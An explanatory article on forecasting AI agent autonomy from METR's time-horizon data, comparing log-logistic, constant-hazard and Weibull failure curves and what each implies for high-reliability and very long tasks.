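# Forecasting AI autonomy when rival failure models fit equally well

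## How agent autonomy is measured and why the failure curve matters

An AI agent is an AI system together with the software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, and searching the web. Researchers gauge how much work an agent can do on its own by the length of the tasks it can finish. They measure a task's length by its human time, which is how long the task takes a skilled person. A task that takes a skilled person two hours has a human time of two hours, however long the agent spends on it. Agents succeed less often on tasks with longer human times, and an agent's failure curve describes this relationship.

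Forecasters want to know when agents will be able to complete week-long projects, and when they will do short jobs almost without error. Both questions concern the ends of the failure curve, where there are few measurements. Several mathematical curves fit the well-measured middle about equally well but differ widely at the ends.

The company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, estimated that the agent would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human about 12 hours. In March 2026, METR reanalysed the same test results in eleven other ways. Across the reasonable methods, the 12-hour estimate varied by a factor of about 1.5, and the estimated human task length for an 80% success rate varied by a factor of two.

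### From tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method, using a suite of 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, such as a nine-minute task to repair the input files of a molecular simulation. The remaining seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and called it Time Horizon 1.1.

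Most of the human times come from timed attempts by professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. METR noted in January 2026 that using an arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%. If nobody succeeded at a task, or nobody tried it, a researcher or outside expert estimated the time.

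These times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. The times also leave out failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including them would raise agents' measured horizons by 28 to 47%.

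In the original study, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and METR scored every run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, METR set the passing threshold at human level. On the eight-hour research problems, that threshold is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours, and an agent that gets most of the way to it still fails.

Finally METR fits a curve to each agent's results by logistic regression:

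success probability = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's human time. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the human time at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, called the agent's 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The regression estimates h and β by maximizing the probability of the observed passes and fails, with less weight on each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. Kwa and colleagues obtained a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025.

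Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the time horizon more generally as the human time at which the average success rate over some population of tasks equals a chosen value. METR's S-shaped curve is one way to estimate the relation between human time and success rate, but the definition doesn't require it, and other curves could be used instead.

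### What the number means

An agent's time horizon expresses the difficulty of a task in units of human labour. A 10-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works unattended for ten hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Length also does not add up across separate jobs, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

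A horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that an agent can do. The people METR timed started without context, like new hires or freelance contractors, and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. On real issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Horizons also vary by field. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter when agents had to operate a computer by sight.

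The 50% in a time horizon is an average over tasks that differ a great deal, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task of that length may be far from 50%. METR gives the example of an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

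A 50% success rate is a low standard. METR points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because errors are costly or hard to spot. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, and they could not measure horizons at 95% with any confidence. METR estimates that measuring horizons at 99% would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero. At present, therefore, any high-reliability horizon, meaning one at 99% success or more, is inferred from the shape of a fitted curve.

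### Survival, hazard and three curves

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, such as how long patients live after a diagnosis or machine parts run before breaking down. The survival probability S(t) is the chance that no failure has happened by time t. The hazard, −S′(t)/S(t), is the risk of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Suppose 100 patients enter a study, 50 are alive after a year, and 5 of those die in the following month. The survival probability at one year is then 50%, and the hazard at that point is about 10% a month.

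Ord (2025) applied these ideas to agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treating success on a task that takes humans time t as survival to time t, measured in human time. METR's data contain many tasks of different lengths but never the same task at two lengths. Reading the failure curve as a record of what happens within a task therefore requires assuming that a task of t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, states this assumption and notes that horizon data cannot test it. The hazards below are therefore properties of the curve, and may or may not describe the course of a run.

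Three curves matter for what follows. Each passes through 50% at t = h.

- Log-logistic: S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)
- Constant hazard: S(t) = 2^(−t/h)
- Weibull: S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The log-logistic curve is METR's regression in another notation, because e^(−β(ln h − ln t)) equals (t/h)^β. Its hazard falls throughout if β is 1 or below, and first rises and then falls if β is above 1.

The constant-hazard curve, also called exponential, is the simplest in survival analysis. The success rate halves with each additional h of human time, so the horizon h is a half-life. An agent with a 10-hour horizon succeeds on half of 10-hour tasks, a quarter of 20-hour tasks and an eighth of 30-hour tasks. Ord reasons that a task consists of steps, that failing any step can end the attempt, and that longer tasks have more steps.

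The Weibull curve generalises the constant-hazard curve by adding a shape parameter, κ (kappa). The hazard is constant when κ = 1, falls as human time accumulates when κ is below 1, and rises when κ is above 1.

To find the horizon at any other success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t. For the log-logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β) rearranges to (t/h)^β = (1 − p)/p, and taking the β-th root gives

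t = h · ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

For the constant-hazard curve, take base-2 logarithms of both sides of p = 2^(−t/h):

t = h · log₂(1/p)

The Weibull curve needs the same step and then a κ-th root:

t = h · (log₂(1/p))^(1/κ)

Published slopes may need converting before they are used in the first of these formulas, which assumes natural logarithms. Nguyen and Fithian write the regression in base 2, so their slope is the fall in the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), for each doubling of human time. Zhao converts this slope to β by dividing its absolute value by ln 2, about 0.693. A base-2 slope of 0.575 therefore describes the same curve as a natural-log slope of 0.83. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, using 0.575 as β would put the 80% horizon at 54 minutes instead of 1.9 hours, and the 99% horizon at 12 seconds instead of 2.4 minutes.

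### A 10-hour agent under each curve

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon h of exactly 10 hours, and let κ = 0.6. At t = h, the log-logistic curve falls by β/4 per unit of ln t and the Weibull curve by κ(ln 2)/2, so their slopes match when β = 2κ ln 2, or about 0.83. The two curves also have the same height at 10 hours, so any difference between them comes from their form. The constant-hazard curve's slope can't be adjusted to match theirs.

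Both values are plausible. Kwa and colleagues report 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.77 and 1. Zhao cites κ fits between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI systems, so 0.6 is at the low end of that range, where the Weibull curve is furthest from constant hazard.

| | Constant hazard | Log-logistic (β = 0.83) | Weibull (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
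| 99% horizon | 8.7 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 95% horizon | 44 minutes | 17 minutes | 7.8 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.9 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 50% horizon | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Success on a 5-hour task | 71% | 64% | 63% |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 36% | 35% |
| Success on a 100-hour task | 0.1% | 13% | 6% |

Between 5 and 20 hours, the log-logistic and Weibull curves differ by no more than about one percentage point. At 5 hours the gap is 0.7 percentage points, and reducing the standard error to half that gap would take about 19,000 independent runs. The constant-hazard curve is easier to distinguish because it is steeper. It is at least seven points above the other two at 5 hours and at least ten points below them at 20 hours.

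The three curves diverge at the ends. The 99% horizon varies 17-fold across them, and the chance of success on a 100-hour task varies by a factor of about 130. Constant hazard is the most favourable curve for short jobs that must be done reliably, but it gives almost no chance of completing a 100-hour project. The log-logistic curve is more favourable than the Weibull curve at both ends, with a 99% horizon more than four times as long and twice the chance of success at 100 hours.

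The hazards explain the pattern. Under constant hazard, the agent's risk of failure is about 7% per hour of human time. The log-logistic and Weibull hazards are higher after the first hour, at 10 or 11% per hour, but fall to about 4% by the tenth. At 100 hours, the Weibull hazard is 1.7% per hour and the log-logistic hazard is 0.7%.

Measuring failure rates directly on short tasks requires counting rare events. On a one-minute task, the three curves imply failure rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1.5%, in the order of the table, and a handful of faulty tasks would obscure the difference. Long tasks have been scarce. The 1.1 suite contains none above 30 hours, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When it released that suite, METR (2026) acknowledged that relatively few of the tasks were beyond the latest agents. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,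 a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds tasks with much longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The failure curve and the growth trend

Besides each agent's time horizon, a forecast needs the growth trend, the relation between release date and time horizon across successive agents. After estimating a horizon for each agent, Kwa and colleagues separately regressed the logarithm of the horizon on the release date and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. The fit that produces the horizons does not use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian stress. One could therefore reject METR's failure curve and keep its growth trend, or the reverse.

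People confuse failure curves with growth trends because both can be called "exponential" or "logistic". With an exponential failure curve, an agent's chance of success halves each time a task grows by one horizon length. With an exponential growth trend, horizons double at regular intervals. METR fits a logistic failure curve to each agent but rejects a logistic growth trend, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. Critics who argue that "the exponential" cannot last are talking about growth, and their argument has no bearing on whether agents fail at a constant rate.

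The evidence for the doubling times is stronger than the evidence for the horizons themselves. An error that multiplies every agent's horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

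### Two kinds of uncertainty

METR publishes wide intervals around its horizons. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of around 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and insists that readers take those error bars at face value. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR computes such intervals with a bootstrap. It randomly resamples task families, tasks and runs from its own data, refits the curve to each sample, and measures how much the horizon varies.

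All those refits use the log-logistic curve, so the interval covers parameter uncertainty, which is error in h and β assuming the curve has the right form. It leaves out structural uncertainty, the possibility that the form is wrong.

The omission has little effect on the 50% horizon. METR found that reasonable alternatives generally gave estimates within the published intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks a larger problem because it often shifts estimates by a factor of two in either direction. But because the curve has only two parameters, results at one end can distort estimates at the other. METR demonstrated this by replacing Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. Although this change only improved the agent's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The agent's occasional failures on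 very easy tasks had been flattening the entire fitted curve.

The 10-hour example fixes h, β and κ by assumption, so the spread in the table comes entirely from structural uncertainty, not parameter uncertainty. With a real agent, a thousand more tasks with human times close to ten hours would let us estimate the 50% horizon very precisely, but would barely help distinguish the log-logistic curve from the Weibull, because the two curves coincide there.

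## The case for the log-logistic curve

METR borrowed its curve from educational testing. Examiners have a table of right and wrong answers, and from it they want to work out how able each student is and how hard each question is. The methods for doing this are called item response theory. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, each student has one number for ability, each question has one number for difficulty, and only the gap between the two matters:

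success probability = σ(β · (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is the S-shaped function from METR's regression. A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. METR's curve has the same form, with an agent in place of the student and a task in place of the question. The agent's ability is the logarithm of its 50% horizon, and the task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time it takes a human.

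The log-logistic curve uses the logarithm of task length, so the agent's chance of success depends on the ratio of a task's length to the agent's horizon. For the 10-hour agent from the earlier table, with β = 0.83, each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by 1.78. The odds are even at 10 hours, 0.56 to 1 at 20 hours (a 36% chance), and 0.32 to 1 at 40 hours (24%).

The S-shape follows from a simple model in which an agent's performance on each attempt is its ability plus a random amount, and the agent succeeds whenever the total exceeds the task's difficulty. If the random amount follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, the chance of success is exactly the formula above. The agent rarely fails very easy tasks or completes very hard ones, because either would take extreme luck. The randomness can come from variation between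 runs or from differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length, and the formula is the same either way.

METR's curve assumes that success depends on ability minus difficulty, through the logistic function σ, and that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Item response theory supplies only the first assumption. As Kwa and colleagues note, its usual methods estimate each question's difficulty from the answers, whereas METR fixes each task's difficulty in advance from human times. This lets METR express ability in hours. Nguyen and Fithian compare this approach with the Lexile Framework, which similarly ties reading ability to an external scale. They contrast it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks using item response methods but produces a score that is harder to interpret.

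### No account of failing midway

The Rasch model does not describe what happens during an attempt. A student who gets a geometry question wrong may have misread it, never learned the theorem, or slipped in the last line, and the model treats all three alike. Similarly, an agent may fail an eight-hour task mainly because it lacks a required skill, rather than because it had eight hours in which to make a mistake.

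Kwa and colleagues read 63 failed runs, 31 by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by an o1 agent, and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeated actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Errors in reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Half of o1's failures came from giving up too soon. Giving up, planning badly and repeating a failed action are more like signs of a task beyond the agent's ability than accidents that could happen at any moment. But the sample is small, and the categories do not record when the failures occurred. METR's first impression, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), was closer to the opposite view, that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. The log-logistic curve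 is compatible with both descriptions, which is an advantage if the aim is only to summarize success rates.

### How well human time tracks difficulty

Giving each task a single difficulty number makes sense only if different agents tend to struggle with the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that they do, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different agents complete. The time humans take is also a good proxy for that difficulty. In a linear regression, the logarithm of human time explained about four-fifths of the variation in tasks' average success rates across agents (R² ≈ 0.8).

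Length is only part of what makes a task difficult. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones.

Outside software the evidence is mixed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Many of these are exam questions, so the testing analogy applies almost literally. But METR could estimate a slope only where a field had at least two benchmarks, and benchmarks differ in more than task length. In some other fields, the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and 2026 work by Mertens and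 colleagues that found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. OpenAI observed that the price of a freelance software job, which should reflect the hours involved, did not correlate with agents' success, and a lead researcher at METR wrote in January 2026 that he still did not know why.

### Two parameters and eleven alternatives

The practical argument for the log-logistic curve is that it needs little data, because it has only two parameters. Results on half-hour and 20-hour tasks both help to locate a crossing at five hours, whereas an average over nearby tasks would use only a handful of results. METR wanted a method that was easy to understand and fast, since reproducing the full analysis takes about 300,000 fits. It also had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters. For anyone with a large enough benchmark who cares about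 higher success rates, METR recommends a monotone spline instead, which is a flexible curve built from smoothly joined pieces that never rises as tasks get longer.

Results at distant task lengths can also distort a horizon estimate. The pseudonymous critic shash42 (2025) pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, give or take 15 points, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model had failed everything between two and four hours, a range with only six samples, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Those failures pulled the curve below the observed success rates at shorter lengths. A METR employee replied in the comments that the logistic was one of many reasonable fits and that the exponential growth trend did not depend on it. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between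 trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian item response model to the same data and also obtained a doubling time of about 4.3 months, close to METR's.

How much each agent's own horizon depends on the curve is a separate matter, and Alexander Barry examined it for METR in March 2026. Barry concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, because it was closest to the end of the task suite and so depended most on modelling assumptions. Three of the eleven alternatives kept the log-logistic form but changed a detail:

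- a single slope shared by all agents;
- a reliability ceiling, which multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995;
- the same ceiling, with an allowance for repeated runs on one task tending to succeed or fail together.

Two more replaced the form altogether, one with the Weibull curve and the other with a curve based on the Cauchy distribution, which allows many more failures on easy tasks. Barry also refitted the logistic and Cauchy curves by least squares, which reduces the influence of predictions near 0 or 100%. The last four took the curve's shape from the data: local regression, a monotone spline, isotonic regression (which requires only that success never rises with length) and a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length.

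For some of these curves Barry published horizons corrected for noise in the human times, along with the percentage change that the correction made. Dividing out the correction recovers the original estimates for Opus 4.6, to within rounding:

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 12.0 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Log-logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 17 minutes |
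| Log-logistic with shared slope | 8.4 hours | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 8 minutes |

Estimates for most other agents varied less from curve to curve. The shared slope, which gives the lowest 50% horizon in the table, also predicted held-out tasks best. After the noise correction, all four 50% horizons fall between 6.8 and 7.9 hours, so part of the disagreement may have come from errors in the human times.

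Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varies 1.5-fold across the reasonable methods, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. The 95% interval for that horizon spans a factor of more than 12. Barry also refitted the standard curve without the public tasks, about 15% of the total, and the 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, a larger drop than any reasonable change of curve produced. Nearly all of that drop came from a few machine learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 does unusually well.

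However, the alternative curves mostly lower the 50% horizon for recent agents, by up to 35%, and often raise the 80% horizon, by up to 100%. One would expect this pattern if the standard fit were too flat.

### Failures on very easy tasks

On tasks much shorter than the horizon, the log-logistic failure rate is roughly (t/h)^β, which shrinks towards zero as t does. Real agents sometimes fail trivial tasks anyway, and the regression is very sensitive to these failures because it scores a curve by the logarithm of the probability the curve gave to each result. A failure adds 0.69 points to the penalty if the predicted success rate was 50%, and 6.9 points if it was 99.9%. The fit can avoid these large penalties only by predicting more failures on short tasks, and with just two parameters it does that mainly by flattening the whole curve.

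Rearranging the formula for the 80% horizon gives β = ln 4 / ln(h₅₀/h₈₀), where h₅₀ and h₈₀ are the published 50% and 80% horizons. For Opus 4.6, β is about 0.6, so its curve is flatter than those of the agents in the original study, which had values from 0.77 to 1. Barry's test with perfect scores on tasks under 15 minutes raised β to more than 0.9. It cut the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and the predicted failure rate on a one-minute task from 2% to about 0.3%.

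Better results on short tasks can lower an agent's 50% horizon because the fitted curve pivots around the well-measured middle of the task range. A failure on an easy task pulls the short end of the curve down and pushes the long end up, where little constrains it because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours. If an agent's 50% point lies towards the long end, the flatter curve gives it a longer 50% horizon and a shorter 80% horizon. Opus 4.6 was the only agent whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test, probably because it was nearest the edge of the suite.

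A mistake in METR's software had the same effect. Until 3 March 2026, the regression penalised the square of each agent's slope, a technique called regularisation that is used to stop estimates from becoming extreme. The penalty pulled β towards zero, which made every curve slightly too flat. This lowered the 50% horizons of weak agents, whose 50% points lie at the short end of the range, raised those of strong agents, and made 80% horizons too low for all agents. Correcting the mistake reduced recent agents' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Kwa and colleagues had found in the original study that regularisation made little difference to the growth trend, but at that time no agent was near the end of the suite. METR has kept the penalty in its code but made it too weak to have any practical effect.

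Removing the penalty did not fix the easy-task problem, because the failures are real. The simplest repair is the reliability ceiling, which Barry set at 0.995, based loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. The ceiling hardly changes the 50% horizon, but it greatly shortens horizons at high reliability. For the 10-hour agent with β = 0.83, it cuts the 99% horizon from 2.4 minutes to about one minute. The agent no longer has a 99.9% horizon, because it never reaches that success rate on a task of any length.

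A Cauchy curve with the same height and slope as the Opus 4.6 fit at 12 hours predicts that the agent will fail 10% of one-minute tasks, while the log-logistic curve predicts 2%. People most want near-perfect reliability on very short tasks. Reading a high-reliability horizon off the plain log-logistic curve means assuming that failures eventually disappear as tasks get shorter.

### Whether difficulty follows the logarithm of time

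The problem with easy tasks concerns the shape of σ. Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's other assumption, that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 agents, they replaced the straight line with a monotone spline f:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success. Each agent has its own ability α, but all agents share β and f. If METR's assumption held exactly, f would be a straight line. The fitted f is nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical 20-minute task in METR's suite is only slightly harder for agents than a typical three-minute one.

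Barry had also tried splines, but they did not improve on the shared-slope logistic. Nguyen and Fithian attribute this to his fitting a separate spline to each agent. A shared spline, which pools the results of all 26 agents, predicted held-out tasks better than the shared-slope logistic. Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller item response model, in which each task's difficulty varies around the value that f gives for its human time, and found the same flat stretch.

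Because of the flat stretch, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one requires a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. Correcting for this changes the estimates most for agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and moves some of them outside METR's published 95% intervals. For the strongest agents, the spline and the straight line nearly coincide, so recent 50% horizons are largely unaffected.

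The flat stretch may partly reflect how METR assembled its suite. Kwa and colleagues noticed that success rates drop abruptly at about one minute, where the suite switches from single-step tasks to a separate set of longer software tasks. If the shortest software tasks are harder for agents than one would expect from the time humans take, that would produce both the drop at one minute and a flat stretch just after it. A different suite might then have its flat stretch somewhere else, or none at all.

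Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the abilities α without converting them into hours. After rescaling, the abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). This is good evidence for the ability-minus-difficulty view, because a model that allows the difficulty curve f to be nonlinear still ranks and spaces the agents almost exactly as METR does. But Nguyen and Fithian conclude that if f is nonlinear, METR's figure is a sound measure of ability that should not be called a time horizon.

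A plateau also makes some horizons unstable. Suppose an agent succeeds on about 97% of tasks at every length from 2 to 30 minutes. Its 96% horizon is then longer than 30 minutes and its 98% horizon is shorter than 2 minutes, so they differ by more than a factor of 15. On a log-logistic curve with β = 0.83, they would differ by a factor of 2.4.

Forecasts about long projects rely on f beyond the tasks measured so far. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the straight line to continue for longer tasks, since the next stretch could be unusually flat or steep. METR's November 2026 update extends into this region, and in it Kinniment and colleagues include one appendix on estimating difficulty and another on time-horizon diagnostics.

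The 10-hour agent's predicted success on 100-hour tasks depends heavily on how difficulty grows after 30 hours. With β fixed at 0.83 and difficulty following the straight line up to that point, the agent completes 13% of these tasks if the line continues and 29% if difficulty levels off. If difficulty rises twice as fast after 30 hours, it completes 5%, slightly below the 6% that the Weibull curve gave in the earlier comparison. All three versions fit the 1.1 suite's results equally well because the suite stops at 30 hours.

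## The case for a constant or declining risk of failure

METR's curve treats a long task as a single hard question. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord treats it as a chain of steps, where failing any one of them ends the attempt. This would explain why an agent that can do an eight-hour task might struggle with a 16-hour one, even if the longer task is like two eight-hour tasks in a row. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing each half, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

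### From a chain of steps to a half-life

Suppose each step takes a person d minutes, so a task of t minutes has t/d steps. The agent completes any given step with probability q, whatever happened earlier, and cannot recover from a failed step. Its chance of completing the whole task is

S(t) = q^(t/d)

The 50% horizon h is the length at which this equals one half. Solving q^(h/d) = 1/2 gives q = 2^(−d/h), and putting that back into the first formula gives the constant-hazard curve:

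S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The step length d cancels out. An agent with a 10-hour horizon could fail 1.1% of ten-minute steps or 0.12% of one-minute steps, and the curve would be the same. So, as Ord points out, nobody needs to know how a task divides into steps.

The risk of failure can be constant even if some steps are harder than others. If each step's difficulty is drawn independently from the same pool, the average success rate on tasks with n steps is the average chance of passing a step, raised to the power n, which is a constant-hazard curve. This derivation requires that steps be independent, that failures be final, and that long tasks contain the same mix of steps as short ones.

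If the risk of failure is constant, the 50% horizon h is a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. An agent that has survived s hours of a task survives the next t hours with probability S(s + t)/S(s), which equals 2^(−t/h) for any s. After ten hours of work, an agent with a 10-hour half-life has the same 50% chance of surviving the next ten hours as it had at the start. No other survival curve has this property, and Ord remarks that it would be surprising in agents that reason.

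A constant hazard also makes the ratios between horizons the same for every agent, so the proposal is easy to test. The 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700.

### How well a constant hazard fits

Kwa and colleagues plotted six agents' success rates against the time humans take to complete the tasks, and Ord added a constant-hazard curve to each chart. The constant-hazard curve fitted about as well overall as METR's log-logistic curve, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord considered it more likely a priori because it has one free parameter, while METR's has two.

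Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, a difference Ord judged to be within the margin of error. Across the agents in the original study, however, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them 3.1 times shorter. An error of this size would be unremarkable for one agent, but the errors all go in the same direction.

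A constant hazard fitted people's results less well than agents'. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant hazard would halve that rate with every additional hour and a half, leaving about 0.4% at twelve hours, but the actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Another possible explanation he gave is that the human curve combines people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard, weaker people would account for a smaller share of the successes on longer tasks, so the average success rate would fall more slowly than a single exponential.

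Ord called these results only suggestive and asked for a formal statistical comparison. He claimed only that the hazard was roughly constant on this set of tasks, all of which could be scored automatically and involved no other agents. He thought this pattern, if it held, would be indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

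Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tried the same one-parameter curve on different tasks, 50 problems from a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. Project Euler records how soon after publication each user solves a problem, and Holmes and Schmitt estimated the human time for each problem from its five fastest solvers. For each AI system, they sorted the problems by human time into six groups and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the success rate. Under a constant hazard, the points should lie on a line that starts at 100% success for a task of zero length.

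Across 22 systems, the line explained a median of 92% of the variation between groups (R² = 0.92). R² was 0.994 for GPT-5.4 but only 0.472 for GPT-5.1, and Holmes and Schmitt could not explain the difference. When they did not fix the line's starting point, 18 of the 22 fits still started between 85% and 115%.

This is good support for the shape of the curve, although six points rarely distinguish one smooth decline from another. Holmes and Schmitt also dropped any group in which a system solved nothing, because zero has no logarithm, which removed some of the evidence about the hardest problems. The result gives less support to the chain-of-steps explanation. As they note, a Project Euler problem usually depends on finding one mathematical idea, after which little can go wrong. If the curve fits well even there, a good fit elsewhere is weak evidence that agents fail one step at a time.

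### Hamilton's declining hazard

Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, doubted that any hazard stays constant for long. People's risk of death, for example, is much higher in infancy than in the decades after it, and rises again in old age. Peto's paradox is that blue whales have about a thousand times as many cells as people, any of which could turn cancerous, but do not get a thousand times as much cancer. This is probably because large, long-lived animals evolved better ways of correcting errors in their cells. Hamilton wanted to know whether AI agents show anything similar on long tasks.

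Hamilton therefore refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve. Its hazard at human time t is

κ · (ln 2 / h) · (t/h)^(κ−1)

so each doubling of human time multiplies the hazard by 2^(κ−1). With κ = 0.6, the hazard falls by 24% at each doubling. Engineers call a falling hazard "infant mortality", because faulty parts break early and the survivors last. A κ above 1 describes parts that wear out.

Hamilton fitted this curve and the log-logistic separately to each agent's results and to those of METR's human participants. He obtained confidence intervals by resampling the data and checked the estimates with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which fits all the agents together. After METR released new data, he reran the analysis on 3 February 2026 with Claude Opus included and found no real change.

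Every agent had a κ below 1. Most leading agents had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a value of about 0.37. The table applies those values to agents that all have a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| κ | Success on a 1-hour task | Success on a 100-hour task | Chance of surviving the next 10 hours after surviving 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 0.4% | 55% |
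| 0.6 | 84% | 6% | 70% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 74% | 20% | 82% |

At a given 50% horizon, a lower κ means a higher success rate on tasks longer than that horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks.

METR's published horizons imply similar values of κ. On a Weibull curve, the 80% horizon is 0.322^(1/κ) times the 50% horizon, so κ = 1.13 / ln(h₅₀/h₈₀). Ratios of four to six give κ between 0.82 and 0.63. For people, a Weibull curve with 50% success at an hour and a half and 20% at twelve hours has a κ of 0.40, close to Hamilton's estimate. These calculations aren't independent evidence, since they all use METR's data, but they show that the pattern doesn't depend on the details of Hamilton's fitting.

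### Why the hazard might fall

Hamilton attributes the human figure to people rarely failing once they understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes. On this view, most human failures happen early, when people haven't grasped what the task requires, while agents have a higher background rate of random failure throughout.

Hamilton's other explanation is error correction, but this brings κ below 1 only if the agent gets better at avoiding or catching mistakes as the task goes on, perhaps because it has written tests or learned its way around the code. If an agent instead catches half of its mistakes at every stage, its hazard halves throughout, so a constant hazard stays constant and the half-life doubles.

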